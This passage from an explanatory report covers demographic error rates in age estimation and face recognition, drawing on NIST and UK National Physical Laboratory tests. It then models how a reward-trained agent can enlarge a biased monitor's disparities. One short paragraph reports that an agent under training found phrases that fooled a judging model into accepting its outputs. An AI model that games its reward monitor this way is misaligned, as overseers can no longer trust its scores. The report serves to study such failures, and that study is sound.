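Companies quote the results that suit them. Yoti's chief executive, Robin Tombs, highlighted an average error of 1.71 years, which applies to white men aged 18 to 30 in sharp mugshots. The figure is valid for those men, but a host at a mixed party needs the miss rate for 16- and 17-year-old girls in bad light.

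Raising the threshold reduces misses with any of these algorithms, but more adults then need another check. With Regula's, moving the threshold from 25 to 28 cut the share of 17-year-olds who passed from 2.4 to 0.5 per cent and raised the share of adults who needed another check from 12.6 to 19 per cent.

### What became of the service in the footnote

De Giacomo and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a real restraining bolt could get guests' ages from a Microsoft face-analysis service. In June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would retire the Face service features that infer age, gender, emotional state and other attributes. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

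Microsoft objected to selling age estimates as a general-purpose tool because software that predicts sensitive attributes can expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. It did not say that the estimates were too inaccurate. It had further doubts about inferring emotion, including the lack of an agreed definition of emotion. The company kept the features for some accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for people with disabilities.

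Microsoft's service can still do the identity part of the bolt's job, but customers who want it to recognise particular people now have to apply and explain what they will use it for. A host who built the drinks robot today could ask Microsoft for permission to tell Clara from Dora, but would have to get an estimate of Ben's age from another supplier.

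## How often is identity mistaken, and for whom?

To tell Clara from Dora, the monitor needs face recognition software, which works differently from age estimation software. The best face recognition software now makes very few mistakes on good photographs, but those mistakes are more common for some groups than for others. In a 2025 test of the software British police use for national searches, at one setting, photographs of Black women produced a false match in 9.9 per cent of searches, compared with 0.1 per cent for white women.

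### From two faces to one score

Age software needs one picture, while face recognition compares two. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes how a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers that captures its distinguishing features. The network usually wasn't trained on pictures of the person, so it has no built-in representation of Clara. The software then compares the two lists and produces a *similarity score*. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the two pictures as the same person.

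Developers choose their own scales for scores, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns against treating a score as a probability. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean there is a 90 per cent chance that the guest is Clara.

In *one-to-one verification*, a person claims an identity and the system compares their face with one stored photograph. This could be done for a guest who gives a name at the door. In *one-to-many search*, the system looks for a person's face in a gallery of photographs without being given an identity. The drinks robot's monitor has to search this way because guests don't announce themselves before each drink.

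Every photograph in the gallery is another chance of a false match. If a single comparison of two strangers gives a false match with probability f, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N people is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold for its one-to-one tables so that f is 0.00003 overall, for pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth. At that rate, a stranger would match someone in a gallery of 100 similar people about 0.3 per cent of the time, and in a gallery of 10,000 about 26 per cent. Some search algorithms don't follow this formula, so NIST tests them separately.

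Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which false matches were about 100 times as common between strangers paired by age, sex and race as between strangers paired at random. A party of students with similar backgrounds is therefore a harder test than a random crowd.

### What the threshold trades

Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. The UK's National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off for the Home Office in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using the Cognitec software in the Police National Database. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets among about 180,000 police custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the database also held a photograph of the volunteer, and in 3,914 it did not.

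| Threshold | Volunteer not in the database: false match | Volunteer in the database: not found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 8.1% |

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns candidates for someone who isn't in the database, and all of them are wrong. Police investigators can work this way because officers review the candidates. No one reviews a robot monitor's matches, and either kind of error can stay in its record for the rest of the evening.

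A system normally uses one threshold for everyone because it can't adjust it to the person in the picture. If the software gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers in one group, that group gets more false matches.

### NIST's 2019 study

Public debate about biased face recognition often starts with *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested whether software could classify a face as a woman's or a man's, not whether it could recognise anyone. Grother and colleagues complain that people widely cited two studies that had found poor accuracy in classifying Black women's gender as evidence against recognition software.

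*Gender Shades* prompted NIST's 2019 audit of face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST had published some demographic results for one-to-one algorithms since 2017, but the 2019 audit was far larger and the first to cover one-to-many search. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

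The largest differences were in false matches, whose rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality immigration photographs, the rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for those born in eastern Europe. Most algorithms produced two to five times as many false matches for women as for men. False matches were also more common for children and elderly people than for middle-aged adults. In American police photographs, the highest rates were for American Indians.

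Some algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern and gave low false-match rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the faces in the training data matter, although Grother and colleagues didn't investigate causes. They also declined to average results across algorithms, because they saw it as similar to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A system usually runs only one algorithm, so its owner needs to know that algorithm's error rates.

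False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and which groups had higher rates depended on the pictures. In the police photographs, Black people had the lowest rate. In webcam pictures from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Better photography can therefore reduce false non-matches, and a person who isn't matched can often try again. Better photography does less to reduce false matches, which NIST finds even in pristine pictures and attributes mainly to real similarity between faces.

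### What has changed since 2019

Overall accuracy has improved a great deal. In slides with results up to 2026, Grother describes "broad durable gains" and names the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

The gaps in false matches have been harder to reduce. One of NIST's measures divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so 1 means parity. In 2022 the ratio for false matches ranged from about 6 to more than 300, depending on the algorithm, while for false non-matches it was almost always between 1 and 2, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported new leaders in the accuracy tables but persistent differences between groups.

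NIST's current one-to-many test searches for 654,431 people in a gallery of 349,746, covering both sexes and four regions of birth. Its December 2025 guide gives one example in which the false-match rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women, and another in which the rate for West African women was about 19 times that for East European women. The guide also cites results in which the rate was at most three times as high as for East European women.

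These figures are affected by the size of each group in the gallery, which held about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 East European women and 11,000 West African women. If people mostly match others of their own sex and region, the East Asian women had more than three times as many chances of a false match as the East European women, and the West African women had fewer than half as many. After adjusting for this, the gap with East European women is about 60-fold for East Asian women and 50-fold for West African women, so the two groups' disadvantages were much closer than the published ratios suggest.

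### The software behind British police searches

The National Physical Laboratory also broke down its results for the Cognitec software by sex and ethnicity:

| Group | False match, threshold 0.8 | False match, threshold 0.7 | Correctly found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
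| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% |

Averages by ethnicity would hide the difference between Black women and Black men. At a match threshold of 0.8, Black women had about 25 times as many false matches as Black men. At 0.9, nobody had any false matches, but the software failed to find 17 per cent of the Black men who were in the database.

When a police search returns a false match, the person wrongly matched is someone in the database, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photograph, so the effect depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if search photographs had the same ethnic mix as arrests. Among the groups tested, Black women make up about 1 per cent of arrests but would be 9 per cent of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold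 of 0.7. White men make up 69 per cent of arrests and would be 29 per cent of those candidates. These estimates assume a database with equal numbers from each group, like the one in the test.

Police had already tried a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered an increase, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained about losing leads. With the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

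In the laboratory's test, raising the setting from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 correct identifications in 100, too few to explain so large a fall on their own. Police may have moved between other settings, but much of what they lost was probably either false matches or correct matches from much poorer photographs than the laboratory's.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to say which threshold police now use. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because the real database holds more than 19 million photographs, over 100 times as many as the test. If false matches grow in proportion to the database, then at a threshold of 0.85, roughly 20 per cent of searches for people who aren't in it would return a false match, compared with 0.2 per cent in the test.

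The police were also using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was available. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

### Live cameras in the street

Live facial recognition is closer to the party, because people walk past a camera instead of posing for it. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The same 401 volunteers had mixed with the crowds and walked past the cameras almost 4,000 times. The table gives results for a watchlist of 180,000 faces, with false-alert rates for volunteers who were not on it.

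| Threshold | Watchlisted volunteers found | False alerts, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.4% | 2.93% | 10.24% | 3.14% | 0.24% | 0.35% |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 1.76% | 0% | 0.23% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0.59% | 0% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0% | 0% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The laboratory considers the software equitable at a setting of 55, which some deployments have used, because the differences there are not statistically significant. But that setting produced only seven false alerts, too few to detect any but a very large difference. Three people set them off, one of them a Black woman. The average for the 60 Black women implies that she set off five of the seven, on half of her ten walks.

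If the errors had been random, the seven alerts would very probably have come from seven different people. This woman's face evidently resembled one on the watchlist closely enough for the software to confuse the two repeatedly, so a second reading would have given her little protection.

The laboratory's verdict on the software also depends on the size of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50 and with a list of 18,000 faces, the laboratory expects a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women. It calls the software inequitable in this case because police guidance suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000. With a list of 1,800 faces, the rate falls to about 1 in 3,700 and the software passes, although the ratio between the groups is the same.

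Corsight announced in 2022 that its false-match rates were equal for Black and white people. In NIST's results that July, Corsight's false-match rate for its worst group was 20.6 times the geometric mean rate, Biometric Update reported. NIST's measure covers more groups, and the later test used another version, so the three results don't strictly contradict each other.

The detection rate also varied by place and day, from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus. More of the Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly day, which may partly explain why the software detected 94 per cent of Black men and 86 per cent of white men at a threshold of 55.

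### Ten thousand shoppers

A low false-match rate can still produce mostly false alerts when few of the people passing the camera are on the watchlist. Suppose 10,000 shoppers enter a store and 5 of them are on its watchlist. The camera detects 90 per cent of those 5, and raises a false alert for 0.1 per cent of everyone else. On average that gives

- 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 true alerts
- 9,995 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false alerts

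Only 31 per cent of the alerts are correct, even though the camera correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent shoppers. The same effect made one in three "minor" labels wrong at the party, but it is stronger here because watchlisted shoppers are much rarer than minors.

Now suppose 2,000 of the shoppers belong to a group whose false-match rate is ten times higher, at 1 per cent. One of the 5 people on the watchlist also belongs to this group.

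| | The group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| True alerts | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| False alerts | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 4% | 31% | 14% |

The group makes up a fifth of the shoppers and gets 71 per cent of the false alerts. A guard who has learned that about one alert in three is right would greatly overestimate the accuracy of alerts for this group, where only about one in 23 is right.

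The store could raise the threshold until the group's rate fell to 0.1 per cent. With the Corsight software, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves false alerts, so a tenfold reduction takes about 12 points. Starting from a threshold of 45, that increase would lower detection from 94 to about 88 per cent. The loss is modest in this example, but the police forces that complained about losing leads were not willing to accept the loss in their own case.

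### Are the differences now negligible?

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that the best products have no detectable demographic differences in false-match rates. It cites NIST's 2019 study, which found this for search algorithms from six suppliers. The study, by Grother and colleagues, does report this result and names Idemia and NEC among the suppliers.

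A more recent test of the Idemia algorithm, which the Home Office has chosen to replace the Cognitec software, supports the argument. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. When the researchers lowered the threshold until 5 per cent of searches gave a false match, they found significant differences by age but not by ethnicity or sex. The Cognitec software had shown large ethnic differences at a lower overall error rate, so a cautious threshold alone doesn't explain the newer algorithm's more even results across ethnic groups.

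Differences appeared when the researchers raised the threshold well above the perfect range. At 7,727, the algorithm found 95.3 per cent of Black men but 90.2 per cent of Black women. The absence of false matches within the perfect range is also limited evidence. With no errors in about 3,900 searches, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300, or somewhat higher because the searches involved only 401 people.

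The photographs are a bigger reason for doubt. Every picture in the Idemia test was in focus, with the whole face visible, the eyes open and about 200 pixels between them. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, real searches typically use images from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media. NIST's 2019 study also left out surveillance video and pictures from the internet. Poor pictures lower the scores of true matches, which can tempt an operator to lower the threshold. The Cognitec and Corsight results show how quickly group differences can grow when the threshold is lowered.

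In November 2026, police inspectors found that some officers had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, and that the facial recognition algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

False matches can also be rare in the field. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial and had one false match. At the invented store's rate, they would have had about 500. The trial also led to no arrests directly from facial recognition. One false match is too few to show whether errors were equally rare for everyone.

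So the claim holds only for some algorithms, on good photographs and at suitable thresholds. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told members of parliament that an earlier police test was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Grother and colleagues advise owners to measure the algorithm they use on their own pictures. For the host, those are photographs of guests who are talking, turning away and sitting under the dim lamp.

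## Does the agent copy the monitor's disparities or enlarge them?

If a monitor misreads one group more often than another, an agent gets less reward for serving that group. Because the agent learns whichever action brings more reward on average, a modest gap in the labels can become a complete gap in treatment. The example below uses an invented party, with error rates from the earlier bell-curve calculation for age software with an average error of 3.08 years.

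Suppose every guest is 20 and the drinking age is 18, so the robot may serve alcohol to all of them. The camera estimates ages without bias for group A but two years too low for group B. Serving alcohol earns the robot 1 point more than serving juice, and each flag subtracts 2.5 points.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share the camera flags as under age | 30% | 50% |
| Average penalty per serving | 0.75 | 1.25 |
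| Average gain from serving alcohol | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Best policy | Serve everyone | Serve no one |

Training turns a gap of 20 percentage points in the labels into a gap of 100 points in treatment. The robot breaks even at a flag rate of 40 per cent (1/2.5), so it serves groups with rates below that and doesn't serve groups with rates above it. Flag rates of 39 and 41 per cent would therefore also produce a 100-point gap. Training can also erase a gap, because with rates of 5 and 35 per cent the robot would serve everyone.

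### What the robot can tell apart

The robot can treat the groups differently only if it observes something that differs between them, such as where they sit or what they wear. The table shows who gets alcohol under the best policy.

| What the robot can tell apart | The camera always misreads the same people | The camera's errors are random within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Individual guests, by their seats | 70% of A, 50% of B | All of A, none of B |
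| Only the two groups | All of A, none of B | All of A, none of B |
| Neither | Everyone or no one | Everyone or no one |

The robot reproduces the camera's gap only when the camera consistently misreads the same people and the robot can recognise them. It then learns to refuse exactly those people. If the errors are random, every member of B triggers a flag half the time, so the robot learns to refuse each of them individually, even without a group cue.

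A robot that can't tell guests apart can only go by the average flag rate. If 60 guests belong to A and 40 to B, the camera flags 38 per cent of servings and the robot serves everyone. If 40 belong to A and 60 to B, the camera flags 42 per cent and the robot serves no one. The 40 members of A then go without alcohol because the camera flags servings to B more often.

Real errors probably fall between the two columns, as NIST's test on one man's self-portraits suggested. Suppose half the variance in the camera's errors is fixed for each person and half changes with each reading. A robot that recognises each guest then serves 68 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B, a gap of 28 points. If a tenth of the variance is fixed, it serves 81 per cent of A and 22 per cent of B, a gap of 59 points. A robot that recognises its guests therefore enlarges the disparity less when more of the variance is fixed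 for each person.

### Keeping some randomness in the policy

The jump to all or nothing assumes that the robot always takes the better action. Many learning algorithms keep some randomness, often by setting the chance of serving to

1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where g is the average gain from serving and T is the *temperature*, which controls how random the policy is. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot serves about 92 per cent of A and 8 per cent of B. At about 0.62 it serves 60 and 40 per cent, which brings the gap back to the camera's 20 points.

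That much randomness would be dangerous at a party with minors. The camera flags only 60 per cent of 17-year-olds in group A, so serving them alcohol loses the robot 0.5 points on average. The robot would serve them less than 1 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but 31 per cent of the time at 0.62.

The same jump can occur when the reward comes from people's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. A language model that only maximises the resulting reward always gives the first answer. The usual KL penalty doesn't solve this, because it pulls the model towards the biases it had before training. Xiao and colleagues prove that adding a reward for variety restores the 51 to 49 split. In tests on two language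 models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 per cent.

Matching proportions makes sense when people can reasonably support either answer. At the party, every 20-year-old is allowed to drink, so matching proportions would only reproduce the camera's mistakes.

### The nearest experiments

No known experiment has trained an agent under a face or age monitor with measured demographic errors. The closest evidence comes from language models, where the monitor is often a *reward model*, a network that scores answers.

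*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of 17 reward models but did not use them to train an agent. Each model had to choose the better of two answers to a prompt, first in mainstream English and then in a machine translation into African American Language. Accuracy was an average of 4 percentage points lower on the translated text, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

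The translations may explain part of this. All 17 models scored the mainstream versions of these texts higher, but on pairs that people had written or translated, only six significantly favoured mainstream English, while nine favoured African American Language. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that changing the prompt wasn't enough to correct this.

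Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, trained models on labels they had biased themselves. For each person, a model had to recommend either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. The researchers reversed a growing share of the preference labels that went against the stereotype. They fitted reward models to these labels, used the reward models to pick the best answers, and trained language models on those answers.

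With ordinary reward models, more bias in the labels led to substantially more stereotyped recommendations. The stereotyping also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. With reward models that scored answers on a list of written criteria, the recommendations changed little. One criterion covered whether the model treated comparable people differently, but none could represent which sex should benefit. This limited what these reward models could learn from the biased labels, although bias could still enter through other criteria that happened to correlate with the stereotype.

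The clearest sign that agents enlarge disparities comes from language models steered by a classifier as they generate text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early language model, less offensive. All four relied on data in which people had too often labelled African-American English as toxic. The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on harmless tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. Under the strongest steering with one method, it was almost 400 times as high.

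Perplexity grows exponentially with the average prediction error, so the ratio makes the change look larger than it is. On a logarithmic scale, the gap grew about fivefold. Human raters also found that the steered models wrote worse continuations of African-American prompts. This resembles a larger penalty at the party, but the mechanism differs because most of these methods changed the model's output without any trial and error.

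### Patrols that find crime where they look

Predictive policing shows how small differences can grow when a system's decisions determine what data it receives. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the program draws a ball to decide where to send an officer, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the program adds another ball of that colour.

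If an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one neighbourhood and 11 per cent to the other, the program eventually sends every patrol to the second. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, and it doesn't reflect the fact that the neighbourhoods are alike.

The researchers also used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Patrols that matched the estimates would have been split 56.7 to 43.3 per cent between two areas, but in the simulation the first area ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error. With equal weight on both sources, the researchers' formula gives the first area about 60 per cent. An independent source of labels can thus prevent most of the runaway effect if it is accurate.

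Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols find. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one of two areas, the program ignores 90 per cent of what they find there and 10 per cent of what they find in the other. In simulations, the patrols then settled near the true proportions of crime. Because the method corrects only for where officers look, it would not help guests whom a camera misreads.

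A more recent simulation, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), compared prediction software in Baltimore with the older practice of patrolling known hot spots. Over 300 simulated days, the software was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster. In some cases both approaches sent too many patrols to White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies. Predicting which group a feedback loop will disadvantage is therefore hard without testing the system where it will run.

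Unlike the patrol program, the party robot compares average rewards, which extra visits don't inflate. But it also gets no new information about people it has stopped serving. At a penalty of 1.8, serving alcohol is worthwhile for both groups. If the errors are random and the robot stops serving alcohol to any guest whose first two drinks are both flagged, it wrongly stops serving 9 per cent of A and 25 per cent of B. More experimentation would correct this, but some guests would have to wait for the correction.

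### Equal treatment according to the wrong labels

Requiring the robot to treat both groups alike won't remove the disparity if the host judges equality by the camera's labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) proves this for classifiers trained on labels whose error rates differ between groups.

Suppose the robot serves alcohol to 90 per cent of guests labelled "adult" and 10 per cent of those labelled "minor", in both groups. By the camera's labels, the groups get equal treatment. But the real adults get

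- group A: 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 66 per cent served
- group B: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 50 per cent served

The remaining gap is the difference in false-alarm rates (0.20) multiplied by the difference in how the robot treats the two labels (0.80), which gives 0.16. The gap grows as the robot follows the labels more closely.

Enforcing equality using wrong labels can also hurt the group whose labels are correct. Wang, Liu and Levy reversed 30 per cent of the women's labels in a standard dataset and left the men's unchanged. They then required the classifier to accept equal shares of the women and men labelled positive. Accuracy on the true labels fell from 91.6 to 88.3 per cent for women and from 80.4 to 73.0 per cent for men. The classifier met the requirement largely by accepting almost everyone, including 84 per cent of the men it should have rejected.

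A related approach penalizes the agent for unequal outcomes during training. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this reduced one measure of disparity by up to 50 to 60 per cent in a game. At the party, the robot could avoid such a penalty by refusing everyone. To apply the penalty, the host would also need to know which group each guest belongs to.

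### Choosing the penalty

The size of the penalty determines which people bear the enlarged gap. Suppose 17-year-olds join the party, and the camera flags 60 per cent of those in A and 78 per cent of those in B. If the robot can recognise all four kinds of guest, its best policy is:

| Penalty per flag | 20-year-olds in A | 20-year-olds in B | 17-year-olds in A | 17-year-olds in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
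| Below 1.28 | Alcohol | Alcohol | Alcohol | Alcohol |
| 1.28 to 1.67 | Alcohol | Alcohol | Alcohol | Juice |
| 1.67 to 2 | Alcohol | Alcohol | Juice | Juice |
| 2 to 3.33 | Alcohol | Juice | Juice | Juice |
| Above 3.33 | Juice | Juice | Juice | Juice |

Only a penalty between 1.67 and 2 gives the result the host wants. Just below that range, minors in A are no longer protected, and just above it, adults in B stop getting drinks. Raising the camera's threshold to 25 reduces misses but narrows the workable range to between about 1.02 and 1.04. A designer would have to know the error rates and the value of each delivery very precisely to choose a penalty in that range.

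If the robot can tell the groups apart but not the ages, no penalty works. Suppose one in five guests in each group is 17. At the original penalty of 2.5, the robot serves alcohol to everyone in A, including the minors, and to no one in B.

### Asking for identification

A third action can let the robot avoid relying on the camera to choose between alcohol and juice. Suppose the robot can ask a 20-year-old for a document, which cancels any flag but loses k points for the time taken. Asking and then serving earns 1 − k points, regardless of the guest's group.

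If k is below 0.75, the robot does best by asking everyone, and all the adults get their drinks. If k is between 0.75 and 1, it serves A without asking and asks everyone in B. Both groups get alcohol, but the 100-point gap reappears in who has to show a document. If k is above 1, asking takes away more reward than serving the drink adds, so the robot goes back to refusing B.

The monitor could instead require a document only after a flag. This rule would affect 30 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B, copying the camera's gap without enlarging it. But it would miss minors the camera mistakes for adults, and flagged adults without a document would still be refused a drink.

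Guests may also change their own behaviour to get a better label, which researchers call *strategic classification*, but this takes more effort for members of B. If errors are random and a refused guest can try again, a 20-year-old in A needs 1.4 attempts on average and one in B needs two. After three attempts, 2.7 per cent of the 20-year-olds in A and 12.5 per cent of those in B have still been refused. If the camera repeats the same error for the same face, members of B would have to make themselves look two years older to be on equal terms with members of A.

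### Hiding the cues

The designer could remove information about tables and clothing so that the robot can't tell the groups apart. In the original case, that would force it to treat everyone alike. But the same information may help it tell adults from minors, and if it can't tell them apart, it can only serve alcohol to everyone or to no one.

Hiding a group label also doesn't guarantee similar error rates. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) compared an algorithm's predictions about criminal defendants with those of people, some of whom were shown the algorithm's advice. The algorithm was not given the defendants' race and the people were, yet the algorithm's error rates differed the most between Black and white defendants. Other information about a person can convey much of the same information as the hidden label.

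Adding cues can be fairer than removing them. If the monitor consistently makes errors about the same guests, a robot that recognises each guest serves half of B instead of none. But the robot then has to keep track of people, which a host may not want for privacy reasons.

### Separate error estimates for each group

The surrogate rewards of Wang and colleagues cancel a monitor's errors on average, but they assume that the error rates are the same in every situation, and therefore for every group. Suppose a designer uses the average error rates across two equally large groups. The corrected rewards are then too high for adults in A and too low for adults in B. The penalty must lie between 1.45 and 2.9, which is a wider range than 1.67 to 2 but still limited.

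With separate rates for each group, the errors cancel for both groups and the upper limit disappears. But the camera's detection margin is only about 0.3 in each group, so the guarantee on training time becomes 11 to 13 times weaker than with a perfect monitor. The correction also works only on average, so it wouldn't help a member of B whom the camera flags every time.

The monitor would need information about each guest's group to apply the right correction. Collecting it is intrusive, and guessing the group from a photograph would add another source of error. Broad groups may also hide differences within them, as the results for Black women and Black men in the British police test showed.

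Measuring the rates takes many people. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a miss rate of 2 per cent to within one percentage point takes about 750 people per group, all of them minors, because only minors can be missed. NIST's comparison by sex and six regions of birth has 12 groups, so it would take about 9,000 minors. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

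Showing that two groups differ is harder still. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 2 and 3 per cent, a tester would need about 3,800 minors in each group. Extra photographs of the same minors can't make up for a smaller group if the monitor repeats its errors across photographs of the same person.

### Testing the monitor on the trained robot

An error rate measured before training may not hold afterwards, because training can change which guests the robot serves. At the invented party of 100 guests, one flag in three was a mistake. If training leaves the robot serving alcohol to all 80 adults but only one of the 20 minors, the same monitor flags about 8 adults and 0.8 minors on average, and 91 per cent of its flags are wrong because few violations remain for it to catch.

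Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found this pattern in a language model. They used a classifier to remove toxic text from the model's training data, and in some tests also to steer or filter its output. After the strongest measures, the classifier still flagged some outputs as likely to be toxic, but human raters judged most of these harmless. With the most heavily filtered training data, 30 per cent of flagged outputs contained the word "gay".

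After filtering, the classifier flagged toxic continuations more often for prompts in African-American English (22 per cent) than for prompts in white-aligned English (14 per cent). Human raters gave both sets similarly low toxicity scores, although they judged only 100 samples of each. Training the model until the classifier's gap closed could have made it worse for speakers of African-American English without making it less toxic.

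At the party, the robot's log would hide the disparity. Once the robot has learned to serve only group A, the camera flags 30 per cent of its servings to A and none to B, because the robot never serves B. Anyone who compared false alarms in the log would conclude that A was the disadvantaged group. The host needs to compare which guests received a drink and check the ages of some of those the robot refused.

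Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a monitor's errors on the agent's own output at both the start and the end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the one used for training. A repaired monitor needs the same measurements. In one study they describe, researchers retrained a judging model to reject the phrases that had fooled it, which cut its wrong acceptances during training from an average of 655 to 42. A new search then found other phrases that the retrained model wrongly accepted between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

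## Who bears the harm, and who answers for it?

At the party, a wrong label means that Anna goes without a glass of wine or that Ben gets one. Elsewhere, the same kinds of error have led to an arrest, lost work and the theft of identity documents. In all the documented cases below, employees or a fixed rule determined the response to a label, and none involves an agent that learns from reward. The cases therefore show how wrong labels hurt people, but not how much harm training would add.

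| Error | Who bears it | What they can lose | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss | A minor | The protection the rule was meant to give | Often nobody |
| False alarm | An adult, usually a young one | A service, or the privacy of a document | The adult, at once |
| False match | Someone who resembles another person | Liberty or reputation | The person accused |
| False non-match | The right person | An account or a job | The person locked out |

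The differences in the last column affect how each kind of error comes to light. An adult whom an age check wrongly turns away has a reason to complain, unlike a 14-year-old who passes as an adult. Most of the named victims therefore suffered a false alarm or mistaken identity, while misses appear mainly in surveys.

### An arrest in Detroit

In October 2018, a thief took five watches from a shop in Detroit. City police sent a still from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition search returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb. According to the search report, the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detectives then showed a line-up of six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020, officers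 arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The line-up wasn't an independent check on the face search. Such a search returns people who resemble the suspect, so anyone who then compares the same video with the same photo is likely to make the same mistake. Evidence of where Williams was on the day of the theft could have exposed the error.

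Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that follows directly from a match without other evidence. The city also agreed to audit cases dating back to 2017 in which officers used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

### Alerts at the pharmacy

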